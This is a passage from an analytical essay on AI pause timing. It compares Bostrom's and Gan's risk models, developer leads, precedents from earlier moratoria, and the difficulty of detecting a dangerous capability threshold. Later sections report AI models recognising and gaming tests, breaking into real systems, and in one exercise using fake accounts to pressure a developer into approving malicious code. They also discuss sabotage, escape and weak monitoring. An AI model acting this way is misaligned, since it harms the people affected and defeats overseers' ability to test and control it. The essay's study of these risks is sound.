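Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their wellbeing instead of what they want. Many people care whether humanity continues after they die. Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%.

The best wait gets much longer if the basic equation is changed slightly to include the value people place on humanity's survival. With 50% risk and 10% progress, the original equation gives 9.4 years. The wait rises to about 17 years if people value humanity's survival as much as their own 1,400 years of life, and to about 39 years if they value it ten times as much.

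Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A calculation of average life expectancy doesn't measure whether people have agreed to the risk. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom addresses some of this in the paper. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents', but Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still leaves out future generations. Bostrom leaves them to later work and adds that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The online post of the paper also opens with a warning that it omits other important factors. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this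 half of the analysis first.

I think Häggström's objection weakens the case for hurrying much more than the case for a late pause. If waiting does less harm than Bostrom assumes, there is less reason to rush through Phase 1. But a year spent with the finished system would still reduce the risk more than a year spent without it, if Bostrom's rates are anywhere near right. The case for a late pause depends on those rates and on the assumption that the finished system does little harm while everyone waits. Gan's model drops the second assumption.

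### Gan's model of exposure and learning

Gan again models the 18 months of full-speed development between automated software engineering and AI that beats top human experts. In the model, this period carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters put the danger much lower.

The model includes two kinds of risk. Running the current AI system poses a risk for as long as the system exists, and this risk is higher for more capable systems. Training a stronger system adds a further risk with each increase in capability. A pause stops only the training risk. Safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces both risks by the same proportion, for the current system and all later ones.

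Three quantities determine whether another month of pausing helps. The exposure rate, w, is the monthly hazard from the current model while development stands still. The learning rate, m, is how fast safety knowledge grows during the pause. The hazard still ahead, A, is the total danger in the rest of development if nobody pauses. The net saving per month at the start of a pause is

m · A − w

The saving shrinks as the pause goes on, because the knowledge already gained leaves less danger to remove. A pause of δ months changes the total hazard by

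−[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] · (m · A − w)

A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386.

The learning rate depends on the safety share, the fraction of the lab's computing power that goes to safety research. The share is normally 5%, and at that level each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the lab halts capability research and gives the freed computing power to safety, the share rises to 55%. Learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast, because extra computing power has diminishing returns and half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power.

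Gan's equations give these results for a 12-month pause of that kind:

| Month the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Exposure per month | Net saving per month at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.255 | 15% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.211 | 31% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.143 | 50% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.060 | 81% |

A pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, while a pause one month before the end raises it to 81%. By then, running the current model for another year is dangerous, and little development remains that the new knowledge could make safer. With this safety share, pausing stops being worthwhile at month 16.7.

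Part of the early pause's large benefit comes from how Gan set the learning rate. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so Gan started from a judgment by the AI Futures Project that a regime of safety requirements could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5% safety share, and chose the learning rate that gives 40%. At that rate, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% when the lab also moves its research computing power to safety.

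### When a later pause is better

Pausing at the start is best if five conditions hold. Safety research must be equally productive at every level of capability, and what researchers learn from early models must keep protecting later ones. The current model must not become less dangerous as capability rises. After the pause, the lab must follow the same development path it would have followed without one, and the danger must end when this stretch of development ends.

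Gan also allows research to become more productive as models improve and allows early knowledge to lose value. A later pause is then better if the extra protection it provides afterwards exceeds the sum of the protection the lab gave up by waiting and any increase in exposure during the pause.

If research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best start is still month 0. If half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. Together, these fairly large changes in the assumptions move the best start to month 9.2, but a 12-month pause starting then only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for one starting at month 0.

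The pause's start date matters somewhat more if development is slower. Gan reruns the model with 36 months of development instead of 18. With both changes, the best time to start the pause is month 26.1. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for pausing immediately.

Any danger that continues after the 18 months is another reason to delay later, because knowledge gained near the end would make the following period safer. Gan leaves this out of the main calculation, reasoning that AI still under control at that point could help align its successors.

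A pause can reduce risk even when safety research achieves nothing. If the lab's computing power keeps growing during a 12-month pause at the start, the lab then passes through the most dangerous capability levels faster. The shorter exposure lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises that chance. I put little weight on the early benefit because it depends on rapid capability gains being no more dangerous than slow ones. Many people worry about an overhang because they expect rapid gains to be more dangerous.

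### Keeping the danger and the delay within limits

Gan's main question is whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly hazard will stay under a cap and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise keeps a rival from overtaking the lab.

Without any safety knowledge, running the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's cap allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if they used all the lab's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, but it also has to develop the model in that time.

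One workable plan is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then repeat the original path of development. The lab's computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research afterwards needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's calibration assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received.

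If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as in the calibration, a version with a smaller loss to customers is possible. The lab learns for 7.5 months and then divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year value, and about an 8% chance of catastrophe remains.

A cap can also force a pause to start later than it otherwise would. Suppose research triples in productivity, half of early knowledge fades, and the lab returns to its usual safety share after the pause. With a cap about three times as loose as Gan's, a 12-month pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8 to protect the final models without breaking the cap. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect those models, and by a later date the lab has already broken the cap. Under Gan's own cap, no starting date meets both conditions.

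### Why the two models disagree

The two models assume very different initial speeds of safety research. Gan's rate is 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year, from the first month. Bostrom's researchers remove only 5% or 10% a year in Phase 1, and reach 70% only once AGI exists. Gan's lab therefore learns almost as fast at the start as Bostrom's researchers do during their burst, so it has much less to gain from waiting.

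The models also differ in how dangerous it is to wait with a powerful system. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch. A pessimistic version doubles everyone's death rate during Phase 2, on the assumption that nearly finished systems have made the world more dangerous. This adds about 0.002 a month (0.2 percentage points) to each person's chance of dying. In Gan's model, the exposure at month 17 is 0.183 a month, nearly 90 times as much.

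Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a developer can hold a powerful system safely. If staff can study it in isolation, the exposure during a late pause might be close to what Bostrom assumes. If the system is already in wide use, or could escape or be stolen, Gan's assumption is more realistic. In Gan's model, exposure falls as safety knowledge grows, but not when the system is taken away from customers, which seems too pessimistic about a careful late pause.

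Faster learning near the end doesn't necessarily make a late pause best if the exposure is as high as Gan assumes. Suppose safety research in Gan's model removed 10% of the risk a year at the start and 70% a year by the end, as in Bostrom's scenario, but sped up smoothly with capability. If Gan's hazards along the full-speed path stayed the same, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be around month 10. That pause would leave a 66% chance of catastrophe, compared with 68% for a pause at the start.

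Even Gan's earliest pause is late by the standards of the wider debate, because it starts after AI has automated software engineering. Gan's result supports beginning a late pause before the systems in use become very dangerous, but it offers little evidence on slowing AI several years ahead. Only Bostrom's Phase 1 covers those years, and an extra year in that phase removes the same 5% or 10% of the risk whether it comes at the beginning or the end.

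## Whether a delay used early is lost later

Delaying AI by a year now would be a mistake if it meant losing a year of delay near the danger point. Whether an early delay reduces the later one depends on what limits delay. A developer that slows down alone can do so only until a rival catches up. Its lead is a fixed number of months, so any months it uses early are unavailable later. Governments need political support to halt AI, and it is much less clear that an early halt would leave less support for a later one.

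### Using up a lead

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both advance at the same speed. If the leader halts for three months now while the rival continues, its lead shrinks to three months. It can then pause at the dangerous threshold for only three months before the rival overtakes it, instead of the six it would have had without the earlier halt.

A leader acting alone can delay for six months in total, whether it halts early or at the threshold, because the rival reaches the threshold on the same date whatever the leader does. The running example has 1,100 safety researchers and five years to the threshold. If the field grows with AI capability, a six-month halt today adds 550 researcher-years, while the same halt at the threshold adds about 1,680. If the field grows with the calendar, both add about 1,780. So a leader acting alone gains no extra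 research by halting early and may lose a lot.

Rivals learn from the leader's published work and released models, so they might slow down too when the leader pauses. If a rival moves at 80% of its usual speed during every pause, the leader can pause for a total of 7.5 months before using up a six-month lead. That total stays the same if the leader takes three of those months early.

Fear of losing an unused lead before the end is a poor reason to halt early if the lead would disappear because the rival speeds up. The rival would reach the threshold sooner whether or not the leader had halted, so an early halt would only put the leader further behind.

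A cautious developer that falls behind because it slowed down early might become less cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in an idealised AI race game chose unsafe development more often, though a game is weak evidence about AI companies.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to pause once AGI becomes possible and spend some or all of its lead on extra precautions. The pause would not need a regulator to enforce it, and it would be unlikely to become permanent because it would end when a competitor caught up. If the case for caution were very strong by then, the competitor might agree to stop too, although Bostrom expects the pause to end eventually as more developers reach the same level.

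*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms in a similar position, with safety research advancing at a steady rate. Under one strategy, the leading firm races until its AI is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. Once the two are level, both pause unless their AI is too far ahead of safety research, in which case both race. The leader can therefore stay paused after its rival catches up, provided it stopped soon enough. Gan, describing a two-firm model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, notes that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain.

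### Which developers slow down

An early slowdown that affects everyone equally does not reduce the leader's lead. If the leader is six months ahead of its rival and both halt for three months, or both run at half speed for six, the leader is still six months ahead afterwards.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote several posts on slowing AI in 2023, contrasted a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ computing operations with making computing power more expensive. The ban would stop only the developers already working at that scale. Everyone else could keep advancing until they reached the limit, so the leaders' advantage would shrink for as long as the ban lasted. More expensive computing power would slow all labs by roughly the same amount. Stein-Perlman added that slowing the spread of ideas would hold back trailing labs more than the leaders, which would lengthen the lead.

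That cap is out of date. GPT-4 had used about twice as much computation as the cap allows, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used 50 times the cap in 2025. But a cap at today's frontier would have the same effect on the lead.

Stein-Perlman thought it would be great if all the leading labs slowed down together in crunch time, but bad if they did so in 2023, because other labs would catch up and leave them with less of a lead to use later. Stein-Perlman thought a short US moratorium in 2023 would be bad for much the same reason, but that a strong global treaty would be great, its main drawback being that it might collapse. The risk of losing the lead is therefore a good reason to oppose an early slowdown by a few developers, but not a slowdown that all serious competitors join.

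### How large the leads are

The leading American companies have little lead over one another to save. One calculation compared each company's best public model with the frontier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of that trend to 5.7 months behind it. Google DeepMind ranged from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, and Anthropic from 1.2 months ahead to 7.1 months behind. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead and puts any lead at a few months.

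The United States has a steadier lead over China. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI's tests included some that weren't public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for.

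Other comparisons make China look closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7% between the scores of the best American and Chinese models, though a small gap in scores can still take months to close.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) describes two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader in time. The backward gap is how long ago the leader was as capable as the follower is now. The forward gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's present model. The forward gap matters more for a pause, because it is how long the leader could stop advancing before the follower caught up.

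A developer's lag can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured looking back or looking forward. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind looking back. Looking forward, the central estimates were that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's release, and that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would match it after 8.8 months. These forecasts assume that Chinese progress continues on its recent trend, which might not hold if American companies stopped releasing models that Chinese developers could learn from.

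By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, with Chinese labs under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. A one-year pause by the United States alone would last longer than nearly all of these estimated leads, whether it came early or late.

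A lead over China also isn't a lead over everyone, because anyone can download the weights of models that have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### Whether political support runs out

Political support could provide much more time for safety work than a company's lead. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months, the US government could secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten years. If an early pause made later cooperation much more or less likely, that effect could easily matter more than a few months of lead.

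Grace describes a common assumption that "pausing credit" is limited, perhaps to a few months, and that using it now leaves none for later. Some people who say this probably mean a developer's lead. Others mean that the public or politicians will agree to stop AI only once.

Bostrom argues that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help. Even a useful pause could have this effect, because a catastrophe that was prevented can look like one that was never going to happen.

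Bostrom also worries that people will call for a pause, fail to get one, and lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. This is a risk of campaigning early, but it doesn't show that an early pause would use up support if governments agreed to one. Bostrom acknowledges that even failed campaigns might increase funding for safety research or encourage preparation.

Grace expects a first pause to make later ones more likely, partly because many people who think pausing is impossible, and so don't support it, would see that it can be done. Governments would also have built and practised using the systems a pause requires, such as ways to check that developers have stopped. Grace thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, so people might demand more once they saw that institutions could change its course.

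Stein-Perlman also thought that slowing AI now mostly doesn't compete with slowing it later, except that it can use up labs' leads. A policy that slows dangerous AI would make similar policies more likely later, and labs that had coordinated once might find it easier to do so again.

One reader replied to Grace that the main obstacle is how few people expect AI to be dangerous soon, and that this is already changing quickly. The reader also thought that building the systems for a pause would bring most of its benefit even without an immediate pause. Officials could work out now how to track chips and inspect data centres, then wait more than a year to stop anything. This seems right about the technical preparations, but an unused plan may do little to change the belief that a pause is impossible.

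Another reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. Opponents would have a strong argument against a second pause if the first was unilateral and let China catch up, or if industry groups could show that it had barely reduced any immediate risk.

Readers also argued over whether the COVID-19 pandemic had left countries better prepared for the next one. Scientists learned to develop vaccines quickly, but lockdowns became unpopular, so a government might have better tools next time but less public support for using them. An AI pause would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown did, but its effect on later support would probably still depend on whether people thought it had been worthwhile.

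Political support for restraint could also last too long instead of running out, and that could be the greater danger. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be short could become permanent, for example because people keep putting off the decision to restart.

An early halt could reduce support for a later pause and still add research overall. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year halt today would have to take off the chance of a one-year pause at the threshold to cancel out the researcher-years the halt adds. It uses the running example and ignores the slightly larger field that an early halt could leave for the later pause.

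| Cause of the safety field's growth | All of the early delay lasts | Half of it lasts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calendar time | 100 | 47 |
| Half of each | 66 | 15 |
| AI capability | 33 | The halt already loses research |

If the whole early delay lasts, the break-even figures are the same as when the world gets only one of the two halts. The chance of a late pause can't fall by 33 points if it was only 20% to begin with. But if developers make up for half of the early delay just before the threshold, a much smaller fall is enough to break even. The figures in the table would also be lower if a researcher-year were worth more near the threshold.

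### What happened after earlier moratoria

Moratoria on other technologies give some evidence about whether restraint can be repeated, though the famous cases may not be typical. In 1974, scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, after Paul Berg and others called for the halt in a public letter. No disaster had prompted it. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume.

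Support for restrictions then declined. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as the feared harms did not appear. Several attempts in Congress to regulate the work failed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the moratorium as a mistake.

This partly fits Bostrom's warning, but scientists relaxed the rules because they had learned that the experiments were safer than they feared. Leaders of the earlier moratorium were also still willing to support restraint on a different technology. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, joined a call to hold off on creating babies from gene-edited embryos. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui still went ahead, announcing the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and the next year Berg joined a call for a global moratorium on such editing.

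Some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, has been paused more than once. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It ended that pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for risky proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

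The first pause clearly didn't use up the government's willingness to order others, but it may not have caused them either. Each time, events gave people a new reason to act. The 2014 pause followed safety failures at government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, and the 2025 order followed years of argument over the origin of COVID-19.

The way a moratorium ends can matter a great deal, as it did with nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the two countries carried out more tests than in any other year.

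In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Yet in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The final talks took less than two weeks, after nearly five years of negotiations. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to verify without inspections.

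The broken moratorium damaged American support for stopping on trust, but not for limits that each side could check. It also didn't prevent another halt decades later, in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests. The country still hadn't resumed testing 30 years after that. This is a reason to build reliable ways of checking compliance before an early international pause on AI begins. If one country secretly kept training large models and the others found out, they might be much less willing to stop near the threshold.

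## Recognising the threshold and stopping in time

A late pause works only if, before AI becomes dangerous, someone notices that the threshold is near, people with the power to stop development decide to do so, and development halts. Grace thinks this demands too much precision, because stopping takes time and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Grace also argues that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so waiting until people are sure would mean acting far too late.

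Stein-Perlman was more hopeful in 2023, and expected people to see crunch time coming about a year ahead because AI systems would show nearly dangerous abilities first. One commenter asked for criteria for crunch time that AI hadn't already met. Another thought crunch time had begun. Stein-Perlman replied that the term meant a period when alignment research is much more productive, and that this period hadn't arrived. People who plan to stop in crunch time would need to agree quickly on what it means and whether it has begun.

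### How early the decision has to come

Suppose, for illustration, that the stopping lag is three months and that errors in estimating the threshold's date have a standard deviation of six months. If those errors are normally distributed, the threshold would arrive more than six months earlier than expected about one time in six.

If they decide to stop three months before the expected date, progress halts on that date, and there is a 50% chance that AI has already crossed the threshold. To bring the chance down to 5%, the halt has to come 1.645 standard deviations early, or 9.9 months. The lag comes on top of that:

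months ahead = stopping lag + 1.645 × dating error

Stopping in time would require 12.9 months of warning if people acted on it the same day. With the year of warning that Stein-Perlman expected, acting the same day would almost be enough, leaving a 7% chance of overshooting. That chance would rise to 16% if people argued for three months before acting, and to 31% if they argued for six.

If the safety field grows because AI does, leaving this margin means pausing with a smaller field. A field that grows 25% a year is 21% smaller 13 months before the threshold than at the threshold. The gap is much larger if AI does part of the work. If headcount grows by 25% a year and AI help doubles each person's output every year, effective labour multiplies by 2.5 each year, and stopping 13 months early leaves 63% less of it than stopping at the threshold.

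| Stopping lag | Dating error | Decide this far ahead | Field smaller by, at 25% growth | Field smaller by, at 2.5-fold growth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 10% | 36% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months | 14% | 45% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 13 months | 21% | 63% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 23 months | 34% | 82% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 26 months | 38% | 86% |

The percentages are for the day of the decision. The field would grow a little more during the lag, so in the 13-month case it would be 17% or 53% smaller when progress stopped.

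Pausing with this margin still buys more safety research than stopping today. In the running example with capability-driven growth, a one-year pause with this margin adds about 2,790 researcher-years, compared with 1,100 for a halt today and 3,357 for a perfectly timed pause. But the margin also gives developers time to catch up afterwards. By Gan's formula for a lab whose research capacity doubles every year, a 12-month pause that starts 9.9 months before the threshold delays it by only 7.8 months.

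Error in dating the threshold matters more here than the lag in halting. Halving that error would cut the margin needed by about five months, while an instant halt would cut it by only three.

### Tests that miss a capability

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. It has become harder to measure as models improve. In January, METR's suite had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, on the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

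The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers a computer can check, so a model could become dangerously good at manipulating people without its time horizon changing.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also saturated, with models scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

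METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So for now people have to build the better tests, while AI speeds up the development of the models they need to test.

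A developer can also set a threshold and be unable to tell whether its models have crossed it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

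Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. This was a close call even inside the company. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version of its report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. More access may not settle such questions. In its related study of research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

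### Models that behave differently when tested

Other tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, but a model that recognises such a test may behave better in it than in real use. METR (2026) disagreed mainly on this point with Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

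A case from the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard this is to resolve. In a hacking exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

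Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. Anyone deciding whether to stop needs to know which explanation is right, and can't tell from the test scores alone. The incident also shows that testing a nearly dangerous system can be dangerous.

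METR addressed detection most directly in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

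The review was fairly lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues could read examples that the public version left out, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a problem for a late pause because limited capability is a good reason to think today's models are safe, but that reason no longer applies near the threshold. By then, someone would need methods that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and METR doubts that current methods can.

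Developers can also overlook problems that have already occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which went unnoticed for about seven months until it was discovered in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company also took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers it relies on to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

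### Jumps between models

Developers improve AI one model at a time, so capability can rise in steps. If the current model is three months of progress short of the threshold and the next one adds four, tests of the current model will show no dangerous ability, but the next model will have it. Developers could test the new model partway through training and stop the run if they find a dangerous ability. This would catch a jump only if the ability appeared gradually during the run, and Anthropic warns in its report that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

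Predicted dates for AI capabilities can be wrong by months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. On February 20, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The long-run trend that the forecast started from had put a 12-hour horizon in roughly July or August.

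The author doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has so few long tasks. But if it is about right, the trend was off by five or six months in predicting, less than a year ahead, a quantity that researchers measure directly. Nobody has a direct measure of the dangerous threshold, so predictions of when AI will reach it may be off by more than six months.

METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has also sped up, to about twice its earlier pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, some of this speedup may not last. Mythos Preview seems to have jumped above the earlier trend partly because it was larger than its predecessors, and progress could slow again once other models reach that size.

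Faster progress shortens the time provided by any margin defined by capability. Suppose a government promises to stop when models reach a level that is 13 months short of the threshold at the current pace. If AI progress then doubles in speed, models cover that distance in about six and a half months. The error in dating the threshold also shrinks, to three months, but stopping still takes three months, so the chance of overshooting rises from 5% to 13%. At three times the original pace, it is 26%.

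### Danger before release

The public usually learns what a model can do when a company releases it. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and some of the worst risks don't depend on a release. A model could sabotage the company's research, help build a more dangerous successor, or escape.

On July 15, 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal-only model it called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and it doesn't cover all of those. After the May update, its list still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, people who rely on tests of public models have to decide 16 months ahead instead of 13.

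Outsiders have only recently begun to assess the AI systems that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies' own rules may not fill the gap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

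### From warning to halt

Good evidence also takes time to produce and check. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it involves about 1,000 runs and people have to check them for cheating. A full risk assessment takes much longer. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15 and came out a month later. METR's review of the misalignment section followed on October 20, and the review that raised the early-warning threshold followed on November 5, nearly four months after the cutoff. In the 13-month illustration, waiting that long to decide would raise the chance of overshooting from 5% to about 15%.

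Even after leaders decide to stop AI development, carrying out the decision takes time. A single company can move fairly fast. OpenAI's August restrictions more than halved the chips used for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models within a week. A government would have to write an order covering every frontier developer, defend it in court and check that the companies obey. An international halt would take longer still unless most of the work had already been done, as it had before the short final talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban.

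Three months is therefore plausible for a halt that governments have prepared in advance, and probably much too short for one they haven't. The halt also has to cover more than large training runs. If researchers can still find better ways to use existing models, AI could cross the threshold after the pause has officially begun.

### Whether the warnings get better

People who favour a late pause can reply that all this evidence comes from a time when AI is still fairly safe. Closer to the threshold, the dangerous abilities will be easier to test for because weaker versions will already exist. More incidents will happen, more people will look for them, and the remaining time will be shorter and so easier to estimate.

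In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic still called that risk low, but with less confidence, and it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's November review drew on far more private data than its October one, so outside reviewers are getting more information even though the models are getting harder to measure.

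Estimates of when the threshold will arrive would have to improve a lot to justify waiting much longer. With a three-month stopping lag, deciding six months ahead keeps the chance of overshooting at 5% only if people can date the threshold to within about 1.8 months. If the error shrinks only in proportion to the time left, staying at a little under half of it as in the 13-month illustration, deciding six months ahead carries a 14% chance of overshooting.

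Forecasters could check whether they are close to that accuracy by predicting, before each major release, when models will reach particular levels on tests that haven't saturated. Their errors should fall as the dates approach, including for models that companies haven't released. Developers could also train a hidden ability or a bad habit into a model and ask outside testers to find it without telling them what it is. The testers would need to succeed even with models that can recognise a test. Companies could publish how long each serious incident went unnoticed. If a pause depends on a few months' warning, they would have to notice incidents within days or weeks, whereas the January break-in went unnoticed for seven months.

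## Whether a promise to pause later would be kept

Even if testers see the dangerous threshold coming, the people in charge still have to decide to stop. Anyone planning a late pause today is relying on decisions that others will make years from now, when AI is more profitable, rivals are close behind and experts still disagree about the danger. This creates a commitment problem, because a promise to pause is much easier to make than to keep. Even a sincere promise can fail, since the people in charge may honestly conclude that a model isn't the dangerous one.

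In the running example, if calendar time and AI capability contribute equally to the safety field's growth, a late pause has to be about two thirds as likely to happen as a halt today to be worth as much. The threshold is five years away, so the risk that governments abandon a promise to pause can be about 8% a year. If capability drives all the growth, the yearly risk can be as high as 20%. If both contribute equally but developers would recover half of the time lost to an early delay by speeding up just before the threshold, it can reach 32%.

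### Why stopping may get harder

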